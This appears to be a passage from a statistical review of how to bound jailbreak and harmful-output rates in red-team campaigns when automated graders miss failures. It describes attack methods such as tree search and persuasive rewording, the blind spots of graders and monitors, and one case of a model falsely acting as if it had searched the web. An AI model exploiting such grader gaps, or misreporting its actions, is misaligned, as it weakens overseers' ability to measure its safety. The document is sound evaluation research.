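Zhang and colleagues write that "a silent gate licenses no estimate of true prevalence". This is true of the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which is zero or negative when the grader flags nothing. For example, it is −5.3% with a recall of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.99.

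An upper bound is still possible if someone has shown that recall is above zero. Like Zhang and colleagues' grader, the grader that caught 180 of 200 seeds flagged nothing in 3,000 attempts, yet that result still limits the failure rate to 0.145% if the seeds are representative. Zhang and colleagues make an exception for independent human data, and seeds that people have confirmed count as such data. People can confirm the seeds before the campaign, using other outputs, so nobody has to read the campaign's own transcripts.

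What matters is whether the lower limit on recall is far enough above zero. Zhang and colleagues' gate caught 0 of 23 defects. This table shows what the bound after 3,000 silent attempts would have been if a grader had caught a few of 23 seeds, with the error budget split evenly:

| Seeds caught, of 23 | Lower limit on recall | Bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 0.1% | None (the quotient exceeds 100%) |
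| 2 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 1.6% |

A recall of about 20% is poor by ordinary standards, but if a grader with that recall flagged none of 3,000 attempts, that would still show that fewer than one attempt in 60 was a failure.

The two limits must also use the same unit. Zhang and colleagues' other recall figure, 2 of 9, counts patterns that recur across conversations, whereas the gate gives a verdict on each conversation. Dividing one by the other gives a number with no clear meaning, and they treat their own correction with that figure as only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

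Kaur measures the value of a clean result by how much it should change someone's belief. For 520 prompts, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%, which is barely any evidence for the lower rate. For 3,000 attempts with a perfect grader, the ratio falls to 0.22. It is 0.26 if the grader's recall is 0.9, and 0.64 if recall is 0.3. Only at zero recall does the ratio reach 1, where a clean result provides no evidence. Kaur concludes that when a category of harm is too rare to find in any feasible number of attempts, only more sensitive detection can make a clean benchmark informative.

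### What the newer correction methods assume

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 correct a language-model grader's results with a small set of human labels. They disagree about the best method, mostly because they assume different things about where the labelled outputs came from.

Lee and colleagues assume only that the grader is equally likely to flag a failure in the labelled set and a failure in the campaign, and likewise for harmless outputs. The share of failures in the two sets can differ, so the labelled set can include seeds, all of which are failures. The Rogan–Gladen formula stays unbiased under this assumption because it uses the labels only to estimate recall and specificity.

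Prediction-powered inference instead assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs being graded. It adds the average gap between the human label and the grader's verdict to the flagged rate. With the 200 seeds as the labelled set, the grader's 20 misses would make that gap 10%, so the estimated failure rate would be 10% even if the grader flagged nothing in the campaign. The method would give a sensible estimate from 300 random readings, so it suits re-review rather than seeding.

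Chen and colleagues compare these estimators and find that the Rogan–Gladen formula is the least precise. In their test on human preferences between chatbots, its 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, while those of the best methods were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The theory behind this ranking requires the random sample. When the labels come from seeds instead, the other methods are biased, so the ranking is not a reason to reject the formula.

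The efficient estimator that Chen and colleagues recommend learns the share of failures among flagged outputs and the share among passed ones, then weights each by how common that verdict is. For yes-or-no verdicts this works out to

θ = precision · (share flagged) + elusion rate · (share passed)

which is the calculation that Begg and Greenes used for medical tests. If the grader flags nothing, only the elusion rate remains, and the estimator is simply re-review. A tuned form of prediction-powered inference, known as PPI++, has a weight that depends on how much the grader's verdicts vary, and that weight is undefined when every verdict is the same.

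#### Near zero

These methods were designed for failure rates far above those of a clean campaign. Chen and colleagues simulated rates from 10% to 90%, and they calculate the interval on the log-odds scale, which is undefined when the estimated rate is zero.

Lee and colleagues' interval copes better. It rests on the variance

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² · r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + c − 1)²

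where p is the flagged rate, c the specificity, m₁ the number of labelled failures and m₀ the number of labelled harmless outputs. If the flagged rate is zero and specificity is 1, every term vanishes and the interval has no width. To prevent this, the method adds one caught and one missed output to each labelled group, and about two flagged and two passed outputs to the campaign. The upper end for the 3,000 clean attempts and 200 seeds is then 0.17%, if people check every flag and false alarms therefore don't count.

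If nobody checks the flags, the method also has to estimate specificity. Suppose the grader passed all 200 outputs in a set labelled harmless. The upper end of the interval for the failure rate rises to 0.59%, because 200 outputs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate above 1%. The formula doesn't use the 3,000 unflagged outputs, which already show that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.1%.

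Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the human labels. The shortest interval comes from making the ratio of harmless outputs to failures approximately

(1/p − 1) · √((1 − c)/(1 − r))

For a failure rate of 0.1%, a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, the grader flags 1.1% of outputs, and the rule gives a ratio of about 29 labeled non-failures to each labeled failure. Only about 7 of 200 labels would then be failures. Even if the grader caught all 7, the lower limit on recall would be 0.59. The rule is sensible for a team that trusts flags without checking them, because false alarms are then the larger source of error. A team that checks every flag should use all 200 labels for failures.

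Lee and colleagues also ask when it is better to have people label a random sample directly instead of using the grader. If a grader is right 99% of the time on both failures and harmless outputs, and the sample is large, their condition favours the grader only when the failure rate is between 1% and 99%. Below 1%, false alarms outnumber the real failures the grader flags. If people check every flag, they can remove the false alarms, and the same condition then favours the grader whenever its recall is above about one half, not counting the work of checking.

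#### A test with a pass mark

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) choose an unacceptable failure rate α and calculate how often the grader would flag outputs if the model failed at that rate. They certify the model only if the observed flagged rate is far enough below that figure. The required margin is wider when the human labels give a less certain estimate of recall and false alarms. In their main illustration, α is 25% and people label 100 outputs, which would contain about 25 failures if the model failed at that rate. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 100 random outputs would usually contain no failures from which to estimate recall.

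With 200 seeds in place of the random failures and every flag checked, the test would certify the clean campaign at any α above 0.100%. The exact calculation gives a higher threshold, 0.111%, even if recall were known to be 0.9. Feng and colleagues describe their error control as holding for finite samples, but the margin comes from a normal approximation, which is poor when only about three flags are expected. A model that fails in 0.1% of attempts would pass this test 6.7% of the time instead of 5%, a small error that makes the model look safer than it is.

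Feng and colleagues also measure an "oracle gap", the loss from estimating the grader's error rates instead of knowing them. In the seeded example, the equivalent gap is between 0.111% and a bound of 0.123% to 0.145%, depending on how the team splits its error budget.

#### Limits on recall inside the estimate

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate, recall and false-alarm rate together, choosing the values that make all the observed verdicts and labels most probable. To keep the estimate stable when labels are few, the method restricts recall and the false-alarm rate to ranges calculated from the labels. Each range covers the middle 75% of the plausible values, so the true recall will sometimes lie outside its range. This restriction can bias the estimate, but it reduces random variation. In the paper's tests,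 the average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the other methods, and up to about 30% lower when the outputs were grouped by the grader's confidence.

This is a reasonable trade-off for getting the best single estimate. It is riskier for an upper bound, because the estimated failure rate is too low if the true recall is below the permitted range. The method also assumes a random sample, and it would count seeded failures as the target model's own. If a review of 300 random outputs finds no failures, the permitted range for recall is about 0.13 to 0.88, which reflects no information about recall, and the estimated failure rate is zero.

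The method for calculating that range is useful by itself because it gives a sensible answer even when the grader catches every seed. It treats every recall from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test, then updates this with the labels. If the grader catches 29 of 29 seeds, the observed recall is 1, and a formula based on the observed recall would give an interval of zero width. The updated distribution puts a 95% probability on a recall above 0.905, which is close to the exact lower limit of 0.902.

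The same Bayesian reasoning can bound the failure rate. If every failure rate is also equally likely beforehand, the clean campaign and the 180 caught seeds give a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.11%. This limit is lower than the quotient of 0.145% because the calculation averages over the plausible recalls instead of using one near the bottom of the range. With no seeds, the limit after 3,000 clean attempts is 65%, and even that comes from the starting assumption, which makes a recall very close to zero unlikely.

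These are the results for the same clean campaign under each method:

| Method | Labelled outputs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quotient of exact limits, even split | 200 seeds | At most 0.145% |
| Adjusted Rogan–Gladen interval, flags checked | 200 seeds | 0 to 0.17% |
| Adjusted Rogan–Gladen interval, flags unchecked | 200 seeds, 200 harmless outputs | 0 to 0.59% |
| Test with a variance-corrected pass mark | 200 seeds | Certifies any threshold above 0.100% |
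| Bayesian, equal starting probabilities | 200 seeds | At most 0.11% |
| Prediction-powered and constrained-likelihood estimates | 300 random readings | Estimate of 0 |
| Exact limit on the readings | 300 random readings | At most 1.0% |

When people check the flagged outputs, the seeded results are all within a factor of two of each other. If recall on real failures were 0.3, all of them would be too low by about a factor of three, so the choice of seeds matters more than the choice of formula.

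### One calibration set for several models

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses only recall and specificity, so a team could measure both once and apply them to every model it tests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the case where the grader judges one model's answers better than another's. Any error in the shared values is multiplied by 1/J, where J is Youden's J (recall plus specificity minus 1), so a weaker grader makes the resulting error larger.

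Fiedler had two language models grade the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. On the biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The correction with shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, so the entire interval had the wrong sign. The uncorrected scores also had the wrong sign but were off by less.

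On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 or 9 points behind, depending on the grader. Fiedler therefore treats similar values of J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration set. Separate labels for each model gave better results, though on biology even the best method overstated Gemma's lead by about 9 points.

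When people check every flag, specificity is 1 and J equals recall. If a team measures recall on one model and applies it to another, its upper bound for a campaign with no confirmed failures is off by the ratio of the grader's recalls on the two models. In Bin Safi's tests, Llama 3.3 70B caught 61% of Qwen's compliant replies and 47% of Gemma's. A team that measured recall on Qwen and then confirmed no failures in 3,000 attempts on Gemma would have reported an upper bound of 0.16% instead of 0.21%. FAR.AI's grader missed jailbreaks of Gemini and Grok at about the same rate, so recall sometimes carries over between models.

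Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. A red team can't do this for a model that produced no confirmed failures, but it can measure recall on several weaker models, divide the error budget among them, and use the lowest of the lower confidence limits. If the grader catches 180 of 200 failures from one weaker model and 120 of 200 from another, the lowest limit is about 0.52, and the bound on the clean campaign's failure rate becomes 0.24%. Such a wide difference in recall is also a reason to read more of the clean campaign's own outputs, since the new model's failures may be harder to catch than either weaker model's.

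## What the bounded rate refers to

An upper bound on the failure rate applies only to one way of attacking the model. Chouldechova and colleagues define that way by the criteria for success, the harmful requests that the red team's requests are meant to represent, and the conditions of the attack, such as which methods are allowed and how many tries each request gets. Changing any of these changes the rate being estimated.

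The measured failure rate can depend heavily on the attack method. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests. Static attacks, which apply a fixed change to the request such as an encoding, produced 17 confirmed jailbreaks in 46,956 attempts, or 0.04%. A tree search, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to Fable 5's answers, succeeded on 393 of the 7,826 requests, or 5.0%. At the static rate, about a third of campaigns with 3,000 attempts would produce no jailbreaks, giving an upper bound of 0.10%. That bound would be correct for static attacks but 50 times lower than the tree search's success rate.

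Correcting for recall doesn't extend the bound to attempts that nobody made. If the grader's recall is 0.5, the bound rises to 0.20%, but the increase accounts only for successful static attempts that the grader missed. The joint bound from seeds and re-read outputs has the same limitation, because the readers sample the campaign's own outputs.

The chance of at least one success also rises with the number of attempts. If a model fails in 0.10% of attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B each of 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times, with no jailbreak, and their grader counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the questions. An earlier study, which used a different grader and asked each question once, reported 31%.

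A team also has to decide whether to count attempts that got no reply. In the two types of attack that Franco ran against all three models, Fable 5 returned a non-empty answer 56% of the time. If 3,000 clean attempts included the same share of blanks, the bound would be 0.10% per attempt but 0.18% per answer. The per-answer bound is more relevant if the developer later makes the model return fewer blanks.

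### Attempts that share an attack

The rule of three assumes independent attempts, but red teams often reuse an attack. Suppose a campaign's 3,000 attempts consist of 60 attacks, each tried on 50 harmful behaviours. An attack that works on one behaviour is more likely to work on the next, so the 50 outcomes are correlated. If m attempts share an attack and any two of their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured rate is 1 + (m − 1) · ρ times what it would be for independent attempts. The n attempts are therefore worth about

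n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, that is 3,000 / 5.9, or about 500, and the bound rises from 0.10% to 0.59%. If attempts on the same behaviour also have a correlation of 0.1 across the 60 attacks, the divisor becomes 1 + 4.9 + 5.9 = 11.8. The campaign is then worth about 250 attempts, for a bound of 1.2%.

A correlation of 0.1 may be too low for repeated attempts on one behaviour. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the chance of success vary between requests according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Under this model, the outcomes of two attempts on the same request have a correlation of 1 / (α + β + 1). For common jailbreak methods, the fitted α was often below 1 and β below 2, which implies a correlation above 0.25. At 0.25, 60 attempts at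 each of 50 behaviours are equivalent to about 190 independent attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues caution that the fitted values hold only for the chosen requests, attack, target and grader. The correlation can't be estimated from a clean campaign, because all its recorded outcomes are the same.

### Misses that share an attack

The formula for correlated attempts describes how much a measured rate varies, which isn't quite the same as the chance of finding nothing. For example, suppose most attacks never work, and the few that do each succeed on one behaviour in ten, which gives a correlation of about 0.1. The campaign then effectively tests 60 attacks. A working attack will almost certainly succeed at least once in 50 tries, so a clean result with a perfect grader rules out more than about 4.9% of attacks working. The bound on the failure rate is a tenth of that, or 0.49%.

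The table compares that grader with two others, both with a recall of 0.5:

| Grader | Chance that it flags a working attack at least once | Bound on the share of attacks that work | Bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misses nothing | 99.5% | 4.9% | 0.49% |
| Misses each success half the time, independently | 92% | 5.3% | 0.53% |
| Catches every success of half the attacks and none of the other half | 50% | 9.8% | 0.98% |

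The usual correction, 3/(n · r), gives 0.20% for both of the imperfect graders. Independent misses make little difference here because a working attack gives the grader about five chances to notice it. Those extra chances don't help when the grader misses everything a particular attack produces. Real graders can come close to this. In Bin Safi's tests, Llama 3.3 70B recognised none of the 15 compliant replies that Gemma 3 12B gave to requests framed as fiction.

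Adding graders helps less when they make the same mistakes, as they tend to do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula above the three graders gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine graders gave about as much as 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. These results come from tasks other than grading jailbreaks, although Hossain and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.60, on pairs of replies from a safety dataset.

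### Searches that follow the grader's score

In a tree search like Franco's, a grader scores each answer and the search uses the scores to decide what to try next. A success that the grader misses is neither counted nor followed up.

Suppose a search makes 100 initial attempts and one succeeds. If the grader catches that success, the search tries 20 variations of it, and 10 succeed. If the grader misses it, the search tries 20 variations of something else, and all of them fail. The search ends with 11 successes in 120 attempts (9.2%) in the first case and 1 in 120 (0.8%) in the second. Re-reading all 120 outputs from the second case would reveal the missed success, but not the ten that were never generated.

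A form of the bound still holds. Each attempt multiplies the chance of staying clean by 1 − θ · r, where θ is now the failure probability of that particular attempt and can depend on everything before it. The chance that a campaign stays clean and the product of these factors falls to 5% or less is at most 5%. So if the grader catches any failure with probability r, whatever happened earlier in the search, 3/(n · r) is still a 95% bound on the average failure probability of the attempts made. But the grader influenced which attempts those were. The search will move away from failures that the grader tends to miss, and this will be part of the reason the average is low.

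Software testers have the same problem with fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by feeding software many generated inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the usual statistics hold for fuzzers that ignore the software's responses, but not for those that learn from them. *STADS* (2018) found an obvious bias in the estimates from one campaign with a fuzzer that learns, though the bias shrank as the fuzzer made fewer new discoveries. *Assurances in Software Testing* suggests developing corrections like the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which ecologists use to give more weight to observations that the search was less likely to select. If a campaign found no failures, the weighted total would still be zero.

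False alarms can also hide failures, because a search may stop once the grader flags a success. One attack in Franco's study refines prompts in a loop and stops early in this way. Against Opus 4.8, a later check confirmed only 15.5% of the successes the grader had flagged. The published counts imply that about 1,800 of the 4,346 runs produced only a success that the check rejected. Some of those runs might have found a real jailbreak if they had continued, so the published success rate of 7.7% is probably too low.

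FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques avoid this problem because they weren't chosen using scores. The other 500 came from an experienced red-teamer, so they aren't a random sample of any population, and finding nothing among them gives no comparable bound.

### New kinds of failure in ordinary conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, is about ordinary use instead of attacks. The researchers cut off past ChatGPT conversations after a user message and have an unreleased model write the next reply. They then use an automated audit to look for previously unseen kinds of misbehaviour.

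For GPT-5.4, the researchers also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in real ChatGPT traffic above a certain rate, and tested this on about 700,000 replies from after the release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* defines that rate as the smallest θ for which

P[Binomial(N, θ) < m] ≤ α / M

Here N is the number of sampled replies, m is the number of times a kind must appear for the audit to be certain of finding it, α is the tolerated chance of error, and M is the largest number of new kinds allowed for. With m = 10, α = 5% and M = 10, the threshold is 0.00286%, or about one reply in 35,000. A kind at that rate would appear 20 times on average in the sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found no new kind.

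Colombi and colleagues give a rule of three for several kinds at once, ln(M/α)/n, which would put the threshold at 0.00076%. This assumes the audit recognises a new kind from a single example. Requiring ten examples makes the threshold nearly four times higher but makes perfect recall easier to believe.

If the audit notices each example only with probability r, the effect depends on how many it must notice before it recognises a new kind:

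| Chance of noticing each example | Threshold if one noticed example is enough | Threshold if the audit must notice ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00076% | 0.0029% |
| 0.5 | 0.0015% | 0.0057% |
| 0.1 | 0.0076% | 0.029% |
| 0.06 | 0.013% | 0.048% |

If the audit needs to notice only one example, the published threshold of 0.00286% remains valid for any r above about 0.27, because a kind of failure at that rate gives the audit about 20 chances to notice it. If the audit must notice ten, the threshold is divided by r. Both columns assume that the audit misses examples independently. If the audit can't recognise a certain kind at all, no threshold is valid, because it will miss that kind however often it appears.

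The evidence about the audit's recall comes from a single case. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and the researchers found that auditing a simulation would have revealed this before release. They call this limited evidence, based on one fairly common behaviour.

The failure rate in a simulated population can be far from the real one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of this same "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The prediction was below the threshold of 2.86 per 100,000, while the real rate was about 12 times the threshold. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which correcting for the audit's recall would not fix.

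The real traffic in the study was also only part of OpenAI's traffic. It excluded business accounts, the coding product Codex, developers using the API, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

### A panel that sees only candidate successes

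Franco used a model to score each answer during the attack, then a panel of five models from different companies to judge the answers it had flagged. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five labeled it harmful. The panel judged 6,840 flagged attempts and confirmed 3,217, or 47%. It did not review the other attempts, about 142,000 across the three target models.

Because Franco kept every vote, the study can show how the results depend on the number required. These are the success rates for the two types of attack that all the target models faced, tree search and a single persuasive rewording:

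| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% |
| 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% |
| 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% |
| 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% |
| 5 of 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% |

Requiring more votes should raise precision, since more graders would have to make the same mistake. It cannot raise recall, because every answer flagged under a stricter rule is also flagged under the looser ones. Requiring four votes instead of three removed a third of Opus 4.8's confirmed jailbreaks, and we can't tell from the votes alone how many of the removed ones were real.

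One strict member has a large effect on the four-vote rule, because when it votes no, the other four must all vote yes. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled only 20% of the flagged answers harmful, while the other four labelled 58% to 67% harmful. Suppose each of those four detects 90% of real jailbreaks, Gemini detects 30%, and their errors are independent. The panel's recall would be 0.96 if three votes were required, 0.74 if four were required and 0.20 if all five were required.

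If the scoring model catches 80% of real jailbreaks and the panel accepts 74% of those, the whole procedure has a recall of 0.59. This raises the upper bound on the jailbreak rate in cases where the study found no jailbreaks. For example, Fable 5 had no confirmed jailbreak on about 725 persuasively reworded cybersecurity requests, so the upper bound is 0.41% with perfect recall and 0.70% with a recall of 0.59.

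Franco acknowledges that the panel "filters precision, not recall" and concludes that the reported rates are lower bounds. That follows only if the panel confirms few harmless answers. Franco read a small random sample of the answers that all five graders had called harmful and found no systematic errors. About a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with a refusal or an educational framing, but then mostly supplied what the attacker wanted.

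Franco doesn't report re-reading any answers that the panel rejected or that the scoring model judged safe. The paper mentions an audited sample for the static attacks but doesn't describe it. The answers that open with a refusal are a good reason to check, because the opening could have misled the scoring model into judging them safe, in which case they would never have reached the panel.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, had people check answers that automatic graders had passed. On the same answers from small open models, IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% and the HarmBench classifier 0.3%. Reviewers who didn't know the graders' verdicts judged 14% of the answers Granite flagged to be harmful, 79% of those HarmBench flagged, and 3% of those both passed (95% interval 1% to 9%). If those figures all describe the same mix of answers, the two graders together caught about a fifth of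 the harmful ones. Across the 95% interval, that share ranges from under a tenth to nearly half.

Even a much lower elusion rate would matter for Franco's lowest figures. The panel confirmed 33 jailbreaks of Fable 5 in 7,826 persuasive attempts, or 0.42%. Many attempts drew an empty reply, leaving only about 4,800 answers. If 1% of the answers that the scoring model passed were harmful, there would be about 47 more jailbreaks, and the true rate would be 1.0%. The same 1% would raise Opus 4.8's rate for this attack only from 3.0% to about 3.9%.
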